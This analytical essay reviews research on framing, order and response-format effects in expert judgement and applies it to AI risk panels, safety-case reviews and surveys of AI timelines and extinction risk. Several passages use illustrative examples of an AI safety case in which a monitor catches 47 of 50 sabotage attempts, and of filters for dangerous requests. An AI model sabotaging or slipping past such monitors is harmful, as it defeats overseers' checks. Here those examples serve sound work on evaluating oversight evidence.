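Familiarity with the specific quantity being judged seems to protect people from framing more than general skill with numbers does. In Leong and colleagues' basketball experiment, people who knew the game were much less affected by the wording of a question about basketball, but this advantage did not extend to a question about medical treatment. The senior economists may have had a similar advantage, since they had presumably paid many conference fees and knew that a discount for early registration is equivalent to a penalty for late registration.

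People usually acquire such knowledge through feedback, but feedback is poor at exposing framing effects. A clinician who keeps a patient in hospital never learns whether he would have hurt anyone outside. If she discharges him and he attacks someone, she learns that the decision turned out badly, but not that she would have decided differently had the report said "20 out of 100". To discover that, she would have to see both versions of the report, which almost never happens at work. Even car mechanics, who soon find out whether a repair worked, overlook causes that are missing from a list of possible faults.

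Feedback from other people can reinforce framing effects. Mayiwar cites research by Dorison and Heller (2022) in which people trusted decision-makers more, and thought them better leaders, when their choices shifted with the frame. A manager who is more or less cautious depending on the wording may seem to understand what is at stake.

There is little evidence that high stakes make people more careful about framing. The junior economists had real money at risk and still appeared to respond to the wording. The $50 at stake was also a larger share of the price for them, at about a third of their early fee compared with a quarter of the seniors'. The breast cancer study found no effect where the stakes were highest, but it could easily have missed one for the reasons given above.

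People who have already made up their minds may also ignore the wording. In the dissertation *Human decision-making in medicine*, physicians choosing treatments showed the usual framing effect for patients with haemophilia but none for patients who injected drugs. One plausible explanation is that the physicians had firmer opinions about the second group, so the wording influenced them less. If so, their consistency reflected their attitude to the patients rather than good judgement. A panel that gives the same answer under every frame may similarly be well informed, or it may have decided beforehand.

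### Which of these conditions hold for AI risk?

None of these studies tested AI researchers, so applying their findings to AI risk is an inference. Davies and Roy-Stang argue that errors in human judgement could undermine work on AI safety, with potentially catastrophic consequences. Their argument doesn't establish the size of any framing effect in this field, which only experiments on the relevant experts can measure.

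Expertise probably helps with some of what a panel has to judge. Engineers who build filters for dangerous requests know how often such filters fail, much as the basketball fans knew how often players miss, so "stops 99%" and "lets one in a hundred through" should look much the same to them. But this protection may be narrow. An expert in training language models has no such reference point for how often hospitals or power grids recover from an attack, even if the safety case covers both.

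Experts estimating the risk of extinction or another unprecedented disaster have no typical rate in mind and get almost no feedback, so the conditions for resisting framing are about as bad as they could be. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is compatible with a yearly risk of one in a thousand or one in a million. Superforecasters get regular feedback on short-range questions, and have probably learned from it to treat numbers with care. But each question resolves under only one wording, so even a forecaster with an excellent record may never have found out how much a different wording would have changed her forecast.

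The gist account also suggests that panellists may see "some chance of extinction" as different in kind from "no real chance of extinction", but see 0.1% and 1% as both just small. If so, a description that makes extinction seem possible could affect their judgement more than any figure in it, and they might then have to choose a number to fit that judgement.

The influence of stakes and settled opinions is harder to assess. A researcher loses nothing by answering a survey carelessly, whereas the reviewer of a safety case may have to defend the verdict if something goes wrong. Many people in the field have also publicly stated their probability of catastrophe, and they can repeat that number however the question is worded. A split-sample test would then show a small framing effect, even though repeating the number doesn't make it any better.

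If this inference is right, framing should affect the same experts more on some questions than on others. An organiser could check this with two split-sample tests, one on a technical failure rate that the field measures routinely and one on the probability of a catastrophe. The wording should matter less for the failure rate. If it mattered equally little for both, and panellists were not just repeating numbers they had given before, that would be good evidence that expertise protects against framing.

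## Does thinking longer or harder reduce the effect?

Thinking longer or harder usually doesn't reduce framing effects. Wording sways people more when they have only a second to answer than when they have slightly longer. But once they have had time to read the question properly, extra thought seems to make little difference, and in some experiments it made the effect larger.

"Reflection" can mean three activities that may have different results. Suppose a reviewer reads in a safety case that a monitoring system caught 47 of 50 attempts at sabotage. She could spend another hour on that sentence, write a paragraph explaining why it reassures her, or rewrite it as "three of the 50 attempts went unnoticed" and see whether it still reassures her. The first two leave her with the original wording, and there is little evidence that either reduces the framing effect. Rewriting is more promising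 because it gives her a second frame to compare with the first, but researchers have hardly tested it.

### A forced pause for philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) found that philosophers were as prone to order effects as other people. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they tried to eliminate these effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

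A random half of the participants had to reflect on each case. After reading it, they had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, with the text still on the screen. The instructions asked them to think of arguments for and against the action and to consider how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case", which comes close to telling them what the experiment was about.

The first two cases were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people and somebody can save them by killing one. In one version, the person flips a switch that diverts the vehicle onto a sidetrack, where it kills someone else. In the other, the person either pushes a hiker into its path or drops someone there through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). On average, they rated flipping the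 switch 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When the switch came first, 24% gave flipping it and pushing the hiker the same rating, compared with 45% when it came second.

Participants then answered two problems modelled on the disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown. One problem described the outcomes as lives saved and the other as deaths. On the first problem they answered, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 79% when they read about deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%. The philosophers' gap was slightly larger, but chance could easily explain the difference.

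The forced pause raised the median time on the first of these two problems from 45 to 77 seconds, but neither the framing effect nor the order effects became detectably smaller. Participants hadn't simply ignored the instructions, because reflection changed their moral judgements. Of those who had to reflect, 39% gave the two trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. The sample was large enough that the analysis would very probably have detected a fall in the framing gap from about 45 percentage points to about 27, but it could have missed a smaller reduction.

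Schwitzgebel and Cushman also looked for a level of expertise at which the effects disappeared. Of the philosophers, 62% already knew about framing effects or loss aversion, 13% considered themselves experts on them, and 26% said they had held a stable opinion about the subject before the experiment. None of these groups was detectably less affected by the wording. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who gave the two trolley cases the same rating was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. Among the other philosophers, it was 42% and 52%. The ethicists therefore appeared more affected by order, though this difference could be due to chance.

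These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result. Only about 65 philosophers claimed expertise on framing, and even a large reduction in the effect could go unnoticed in a group that small. Participants also reported how stable their opinions were after judging the cases, and they may have been wrong.

Joachim Horvath, who later ran the study of five moral scenarios with Wiegmann, raised a different objection in the comments on Schwitzgebel's (2014) summary, *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*. He argued that philosophers might give unstable answers in a questionnaire with little confidence and never defend them in print, and he suggested asking how confident they were. Schwitzgebel thought this worth trying, but pointed out that careful consideration can lower a person's confidence. Even if Horvath is right about philosophers, a risk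 panel has less protection, because the number a panellist writes down usually goes into the report.

### How much time do people need?

The clearest evidence that more time can reduce the effect comes from very fast decisions. In *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016) gave people a sum of money or points, then a choice between a sure option and a gamble with the same average result. For example, someone who started with $78 could take a sure $20, described as either "keep $20" or "lose $58", or gamble on keeping all $78.

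| Experiment | Time allowed | Chose gamble, "keep" wording | Chose gamble, "lose" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 students, imaginary money | 1 second | 31% | 65% |
| | No limit | 40% | 59% |
| 13 students, real payments | 1.25 seconds | 49% | 68% |
| | No limit | 54% | 66% |
| 52 students, real payments | 1 second | 51% | 65% |
| | 3 seconds | 58% | 62% |

The wording mattered more under time pressure in all three experiments. Guo and colleagues took this as support for the theory that framing effects come from fast, emotional thinking, which slower, more analytical thinking can correct when there is time. But the participants didn't deliberate for long in any condition. Even with no time limit, students in the first experiment took about two seconds on average.

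*Time to Pay Attention?*, which reports a preregistered replication with 40 adults, offers a simpler explanation. It attributes the larger effect to what people look at first. Someone in a hurry may see the word "keep" or "lose" and choose before reading the rest. If so, extra time helps because it lets people finish reading, and the benefit should stop once they have.

Experiments with longer time limits give little reason to expect any further benefit. In 1993 Svenson and Benson found that a 40-second deadline made the framing effect smaller. In *More thought* (2004), Igou and Bless likewise found the largest effects among people who spent more time on problems like the disease problem. In one comparison, framing affected people who had to answer within 35 seconds less than people who had 95 seconds. In *On undesirable consequences of thinking* (2007), Igou and Bless describe an experiment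 in which they used accountability to motivate people to think harder, which also made the effect larger.

Their explanation is that a short description leaves gaps, and people who think hard fill them in. If the frame guides what they add, thinking more leads them to add more details that agree with it. Extra thought did not enlarge the effect when the context left no gaps to fill. Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010), in *Memory reflected in our decisions*, suggest a similar explanation for why people with high working memory capacity showed clear framing effects and people with low capacity did not, although they tested only 86 people.

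In a much larger experiment, slowing people down neither helped nor hurt. Lawson, Larrick and colleagues (2021), in *Framing, Fast and Slow*, gave 1,846 people six types of framing problem and made some decide quickly and others slowly. When people saw the two versions of a problem on different days, the slow group answered more consistently than the fast group, but no more consistently than people who decided at their own pace.

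These results may be consistent if people need a few seconds to read a question and then use any extra time mostly to elaborate on what they have read. This is a guess, because none of the experiments covered the whole range from one second to a minute and a half. If the guess is right, it is a problem for panels on AI risk, whose members are rarely in a hurry. A question about losing control of an AI system leaves out nearly everything about how the event would happen, so a conscientious panellist has to imagine much more than for a question about how many test requests a filter blocked.

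### Giving reasons

*Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003) reviews early studies that asked people to justify their choices, which gave mixed results. In one study, Takemura found no framing effect among people who gave reasons. In another, 54% of those who gave reasons chose the gamble when it was framed as gains, and 81% chose it when it was framed as losses. Takemura didn't count this as a framing effect because most people chose the gamble with both wordings. LeBoeuf and Shafir reasonably object that a framing effect should be judged by how much the wording changes people's choices, not by whether it changes which option the majority picks.

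Sieck and Yates found that having people justify their choices reduced the framing effect, but only when they had to think about the problem for 50 minutes before choosing. Even then, a gap of 18 points remained in the disease problem. It is unclear whether giving reasons or the long wait reduced the effect, since people may have partly forgotten the original wording.

LeBoeuf and Shafir ran a broader test with 365 Princeton undergraduates and seven framing problems, including the disease problem and the choice between surgery and radiation for cancer. Half the students had to explain their choices briefly. Everyone also completed a questionnaire on need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. All seven problems produced framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested 28 interactions among wording, justification and need for cognition, and only one was statistically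 significant. In the cancer problem, the wording clearly affected students who gave reasons but had no significant effect on those who didn't, which is the opposite of what we would expect if thinking harder reduced framing effects. With 28 tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

Students who enjoyed thinking were no less susceptible to framing. On average, 63% of a student's answers went in the direction the frame favoured, compared with the 50% expected if wording had no influence. This share had almost no correlation (0.02) with need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking. Other research on thinking style has also tended to find small effects, according to *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018). In the study of accountants and students described earlier, students who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers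 showed larger framing effects.

One reason justifying a choice doesn't reduce the framing effect may be that the frame influences which reasons come to mind. In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) asked people to list their arguments about a version of the disease problem. Those who read about gains listed arguments for the sure option earlier and more often than those who read about losses, and this difference statistically accounted for at least part of the framing effect.

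Philosophers may even adjust their principles in this way. In their 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants about the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. The doctrine would justify judging the pusher more harshly than the person at the switch. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had read the switch case first endorsed it, but only 46% of those who had read the push case first did. The 2015 study didn't reproduce this result (59% and 62%, respectively), so the effect on principles deserves less confidence than the order effects on the cases themselves.

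A written rationale can still be useful because it shows other people which considerations a panellist used, and they may notice that something is missing. The students in these experiments wrote only brief explanations, whereas a safety reviewer may write several pages. But there is no good evidence that writing more would stop the original frame from influencing her judgement.

### Writing a different description

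Rewriting a question is a more direct way to address framing. In an experiment with 257 people, researchers asked some participants to write out the options as they would describe them to a friend. Those who did this and also scored high on need for cognition showed no framing effect. That group was probably only about a quarter of the sample, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The instructions also didn't require a different frame, and some people may have copied phrases such as "will be saved".

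Schwitzgebel and Cushman's result is a reason not to rely on a reminder alone. They told participants to consider other descriptions, and converting 200 saved out of 800 into 600 deaths takes one subtraction. But they didn't ask anyone to write the other version down, so participants may have thought about the moral arguments instead. LeBoeuf and Shafir report that earlier studies had some success when researchers supplied the missing description themselves, combining information from both frames. This suggests that a second description can help if people have it in front of them, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can be relied on to produce it.

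Rewording a claim would probably help most with equivalence framing, where a reviewer can use simple arithmetic to turn "47 of 50 attempts caught" into "three of 50 missed". With emphasis framing, she has to know what the author gave little attention to. If the safety case says little about what the three undetected attempts could have done, she can't find out by rewording the detection rate.

### Why people who see both versions look more consistent

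Some of the more encouraging evidence that careful thinkers are less affected by framing comes from within-person designs like Mayiwar's, in which each person answers both versions of a question. People who notice that the two versions are equivalent can correct their second answer. They can't do this in a between-person design, such as a split-sample test, because each person sees only one version.

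In a second experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 students both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart. Among students high in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy thinking), 79% chose the same option both times, compared with 65% of those low in it. But the wording of the first version they saw affected both groups equally. Overall, 25% chose the gamble when they first read about lives saved, and 57% when they first read about deaths. Students who liked thinking were better at recognising the second problem and repeating their first answer, but the frame had already influenced that answer.

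Lawson and colleagues found the same pattern when both versions appeared together. People became more consistent, but they seemed to anchor on whichever version they read first. If the version about gains came first, more of them chose the sure option both times. The academics in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment also carried their first answers over to the second problem, even though the two problems had different stories and numbers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman think this counts against Mandel's explanation that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". If the wording itself justified the choice, it should have had the same influence whether people read it first or second.

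Consistent answers are poor evidence that a panellist is unaffected by framing. Suppose she would choose the sure program if she read only about lives saved (version A), and the gamble if she read only about deaths (version B). If she reads both versions and repeats her first answer, she chooses the sure program twice when A comes first and the gamble twice when B comes first. Her answers are consistent in either case, even though the order determined which option she chose.

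A panel organiser can check for this by randomising which version each member sees first, recording their answer, then showing them the other version and letting them revise. If members who first read "47 of 50 caught" still rate the monitoring system higher than those who first read "three of 50 missed", and the difference is larger than chance would explain, seeing the second version has made each member's answers consistent without removing the influence of the first.

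## How far do AI experts' estimates move with the wording of the question?

AI experts' forecasts of when machines will match people can move by decades when the wording changes, but their estimates of the risk of human extinction have moved much less. In the largest survey that varied the wording, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% or 10% in every version. The change that had the biggest effect on the public was asking for odds, with examples, instead of a percentage. The public's median estimate fell from one in 20 to one in 15 million. Nobody seems to have tested this change on experts.

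### Every task or every occupation

Most of the evidence comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation.

| Question | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
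|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

Machines that beat people at every task could presumably do any job made up of those tasks, so the second event should come no later than the first. But respondents put it 69 years later, and the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues do not call this a pure framing effect. That would require both questions to describe the same event, and respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. The questions also differed in their instructions. Only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people answering about occupations could allow for a war or an economic collapse. The question about occupations also came after several about particular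 jobs, the last of which asked respondents to name a job likely to be among the last to become automatable.

Much of the gap may arise because one group was first asked to name a job likely to be automated last. Its members most often chose jobs in computing or mathematics, followed by science and health care. Respondents who have just estimated a date for the hardest job they can think of can hardly give an earlier date for all jobs together. The other group was not prompted to think of the hardest task. Putting a similar request before both questions would show how much difference it makes.

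The gap also looks larger in years than in probabilities. The forecast for occupations rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a percentage point per year. At that rate, lowering the probabilities by ten points would delay the 50% date by roughly two decades. Allowing for a major disruption could therefore explain part of the 69-year gap, even if respondents thought a disruption fairly unlikely.

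### Naming a year or naming a probability

The comparison of response formats is easier to interpret, because both groups read the same definition of the same event. For the question about every task, 837 respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years (2057, counting from 2023). Another 875 gave years for fixed probabilities, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years (2040). Asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

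The formats may produce different estimates because each makes a different answer easy. A doubtful respondent who sees fixed years can write 30% beside the most distant one, and the curve researchers fit to her answers may not reach 50% for decades. If they instead ask her for the year when the chance reaches 50%, she has to name one or write "never", and a year within her lifetime may come to mind more easily than one in the next century. This is a guess, since Grace and colleagues did not test why the estimates differ.

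Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the combined forecast for every task moved 13 years earlier. The difference between formats is larger, at 17 years, so anyone who compared a fixed-years survey from one year with a fixed-probabilities survey from the next could mistake the effect of the format for a change in experts' opinions.

Comparing answers given in the same format avoids differences caused by the format. Among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, the average time to a 50% chance of human-level AI, excluding the most extreme answers, fell by about 12 years between the two surveys (95% confidence interval 8 to 17). The survey is therefore better evidence of a shift toward earlier forecasts among researchers than of any particular date.

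### More recent timelines

All these dates record what researchers thought in October 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts by five types of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the latest large set of forecasts, made in April and May 2026 by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expects it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale, outperform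 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

LEAP's 2050 forecast doesn't show that experts became more cautious after 2023, when the forecast for every task was 2047. LEAP has different members and defines a different event, and its forecast assumes that the event happens this century. On that assumption, experts gave the event a 25% chance of happening before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065. For a forecaster who held all these median views, including an 80% chance that the event happens this century, the overall chance would reach 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reached 62.5% (80% of 62.5% is 50%). A journalist could therefore report the same beliefs as a forecast of either 2050 or 2057.

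These forecasts may also become outdated quickly. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already credited a model with 3.1 hours.

### Three versions of the extinction question

Near the end of their survey, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, lists the three versions and their median answers in the *FAQ* of the research group AI Impacts. The means below are approximate.

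| Event whose probability respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

The first event includes the other two, so neither can be more likely than the first. Respondents did give lower estimates when the question set a limit of 100 years. But they gave higher ones when it named loss of control as the cause, even though that is only one of the ways AI could lead to extinction.

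The medians exaggerate this difference. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answers. Here the share giving at least 10% rose from 47% to 51%, just enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of four points or more about one time in eleven. But the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, which makes a real effect somewhat more likely. One possible explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

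Everyone also answered a broader question earlier in the survey. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better than people, and spread 100 percentage points over five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. These figures ought to be higher than those for extinction or disempowerment, because the category is wider and the question assumes very advanced AI. Also having to allocate points to good outcomes may have lowered them. But Grace and colleagues did not randomise the order of the two questions, so the difference could also be due to what respondents read in between.

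Even so, these differences are small compared with the gaps in the timelines, and no larger than some differences between samples. In 2019, researchers put a nearly identical five-outcome question to authors at two of the same conferences and got a median of 2% for the worst outcome. From the three versions, Grace concludes only that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. That holds across the wordings she tried, but in all of them she asked for a percentage and described the outcome as a catastrophe.

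### Do the questions presuppose danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has objected that AI Impacts' questions presuppose danger. If he is right, all three versions of the question share this problem, so comparing them can't reveal it.

The wording gives him some support. The five-outcome question requires respondents to assume that machines will eventually outdo people at everything, even if they doubt it. The version about loss of control mentions "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as though it were a familiar problem. According to the leakage account, respondents may also infer from the question itself that informed people take extinction seriously. Someone with no opinion could then answer 5% as a polite way of agreeing that extinction is possible.

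But respondents can assume that very capable AI will exist without assuming that it will be dangerous. The five-outcome question includes "extremely good" as well as "extremely bad", and 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Respondents could also answer 0% for extinction.

Grace does not mention Dietterich in the FAQ, but she answers several related complaints. Her invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have based their decision to take part on their views about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so the subject drove hardly anyone away. Half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction, even as an example. People who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human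 machines had the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else.

These are good answers to the charge that worried researchers dominated the sample. They are less informative about how the questions affected the people who took part. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject are unlikely to be campaigners, but they also have the least settled opinions and are probably the easiest to influence. Their 5% could be a considered judgement or a number they made up on the spot.

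The survey data are public, so anyone could check whether the half of respondents who first read about everyday harms gave different estimates for extinction. A more direct test would need a new question. Half the sample could estimate the chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, and the other half the chance that it does not. If the first group's median was 5% and the second group's was 99%, which implies a 1% chance of catastrophe, then asking for the chance of catastrophe rather than the chance of avoiding it would have raised the estimate fivefold.

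### Percentages or odds

The largest wording effect in this field comes from a public survey attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The organisers, Karger and colleagues, asked 912 college graduates to estimate the probability of several disasters as a percentage. The median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample gave odds by filling in the X in "1 in X". They first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a lifetime risk of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million (750,000 times lower), and the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million (600,000 times lower).

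The drop could come from the new response format or from the examples, which may have worked as anchors. The examples may also have provided useful information, since few people have a sense of how rare a 1-in-300,000 event is. To separate the effect of the format from that of the examples, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups that answer in either percentages or odds, with or without examples of rare events. This test would still not show which answers are best. An estimate of 1 in 15 million implies that extinction is less likely than a random newborn becoming president, and the graduates may not have believed that any more firmly than they had believed 5%.

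The organisers did not run this experiment on AI experts or superforecasters, whose median estimates for extinction caused by AI, given as percentages, were 3% and 0.38%. In the online discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The staff member thought that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had opinions about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed that it would be smaller but said that it could still be very large. If asking for odds lowered the experts' median by a factor of only 100, their 3% would become 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300.

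Grace and colleagues also think that technical training may protect their respondents from this effect, and Grace gives further reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million but feels she should enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers also stood for tiny probabilities. As far as Grace knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. Respondents who had thought most about AI risk gave a median of 9% for extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. If simply seeing examples of rare events made people lower their estimates, those who had thought most about the risk should have given the lowest ones.

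The argument about whole numbers counts strongly against the idea that people rounded up a tiny estimate. It is weaker if, as Reyna's gist account suggests, people only felt that extinction was possible but unlikely and then looked for a number to match that feeling. On a scale from 0 to 100, they could well choose 5. If they were shown a list that includes lightning deaths, they could choose one in a million, and the same person could sincerely give both answers.

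Grace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison with people who had thought more about AI. Many of these people probably thought about it because they were already worried, so their higher estimates don't show that reflection leaves estimates unchanged. The estimates of researchers who have held an opinion for years would probably move much less than the public's did. This is less certain for researchers who had given the subject little thought.

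An experiment on experts would be cheap, and its result would affect current work. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later round of LEAP about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population. Some panellists may think the probability of such a catastrophe is far below 1%, and the response format could determine whether they report a number that low.

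### A choice of three futures

In its first survey, in summer 2025, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. It can write a song as good as one from a major label, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

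Yarrow Bouchard objected to this set of options in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). She considered even the slow scenario extremely ambitious, and the question had no option for a future in which AI hardly improves. She argued that presenting so much progress as the minimum could anchor panellists and raise their expectations. A commenter added that calling the scenario "slow" influences what people think AI can already do.

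A LEAP report author replied that the question asked which scenario would best match reality, so a panellist who expected less progress could still choose "slow". Adding more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers less careful, and other questions in the survey allowed for much less progress. Some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

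The reply shows that panellists could express low expectations, but not that the choice of scenarios left those expectations unchanged. Another commenter, who had recommended a major grant to the Institute, found the results reassuring because panellists gave the slow scenario only 28% on average, so most of them did not seem to regard it as a high bar. Bouchard answered that people could have found an average of 95% reassuring too, as a sign that the wording had not swayed panellists. She is right that answers to one version of the question can't show whether the wording affected them, because that requires comparing them with answers to another version.

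Offering a middle option may itself have influenced the answers. The average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. When LEAP put slow, moderate and rapid scenarios to its members again in February 2026, the median for moderate was 50% among experts, 54% among superforecasters and 49% among the public. These groups may agree about the future, but people who are unsure often favour the middle of a range, which would produce the same pattern.

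Bouchard also found a problem with how the Institute reported the results. The Institute had announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. The Institute chose this wording because it can eventually check the answers and reward accurate ones, which it couldn't do with private opinions about how fast AI has progressed. However, a predicted share of votes differs from a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

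Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has probability p. She expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and a share b to choose it if it doesn't. Overall, she then expects a share pa + (1 − p)b to choose "rapid". If a is 90% and b is 10%, an answer of 23% means she puts the chance of rapid progress at about 16%. If b is 20%, the same answer means she puts it at about 4%. The Institute can't tell these beliefs apart without asking more questions.

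Panellists may not have noticed the distinction either. One of LEAP's forecasters said in the discussion that he had misread the question as being about the chance that a scenario would receive the most votes. If others did the same, the 23% is an average of answers to different questions, which no change to the report can fix.

The Institute corrected its description. By early December 2025, the report said that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The Institute made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, but left the three scenarios unchanged.

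The author who replied to Bouchard also said that LEAP was including tests of framing and would share more about them later, but no results seem to have appeared as of December 2026. The obvious test for the scenario question would be to give a random half of the panel a fourth option, in which AI in 2030 is much like AI in 2025. If the wording had no influence, that option should draw support mainly from people who would otherwise have chosen "slow", and the share for rapid progress should stay about the same.

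## Which features of AI and of the imagined harm draw experts' attention?

Experts who see AI as an agent with its own goals tend to worry more about catastrophe than those who see it as a tool, but nobody has shown that this view causes the worry. The kind of harm a question brings to mind probably affects experts' estimates. In two recent panels, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 2030 ranged from 0.08% to 21.5%. One reason for the wide range is that a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe in one panel, while the other required the death of a tenth of humanity.

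### Ease of recall, vividness and dread

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman called this shortcut the availability heuristic. In a 1973 experiment, they played people a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous.

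Professionals do something similar at work. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, analysed the records of more than 7,000 American physicians. In the ten days after seeing a patient with a blood clot in the lung, they tested for clots about 15% more often than usual when other patients were short of breath. One patient's clot hardly makes the next patient's more likely, so the physicians probably tested more because the recent case was easy to remember.

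With AI, it is harder to separate what is easy to remember from what is good evidence. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked its members when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who expected this soon pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model. The decision was both recent news and relevant evidence, and the forecasts don't show which of these made it influential.

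There is little evidence that vivid descriptions raise estimates, although we might expect them to because they should be easy to recall. Taylor and Thompson's 1982 review found little sign that vividness affects judgement. The best candidate for such an effect among experts is the study, described earlier, of clinicians who read "20 out of 100" instead of "20%", but vivid images are only one possible explanation of its result.

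The psychologist Paul Slovic, who co-wrote that study, had earlier investigated what makes a hazard seem risky. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many scales and found that most of the ratings varied along two dimensions. The first, dread, combines lack of control, deadly consequences, the potential to kill many people at once and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. Laypeople tended to see the hazards they dreaded as riskier and to want them regulated more strictly.

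Slovic did not find this pattern among experts. In one study, students and League of Women Voters members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while specialists in risk assessment ranked it 20th. The specialists' ratings followed the number of people each hazard kills per year and were little related to dread or unfamiliarity. But the study included only 15 specialists, and when Rowe and Wright reviewed such comparisons in 2001, they found little good evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public.

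An AI catastrophe would score very high on both dimensions. It also has no yearly death toll, the statistic that Slovic's specialists seem to have relied on. Dread may therefore influence AI experts' estimates, but nobody appears to have measured this effect.

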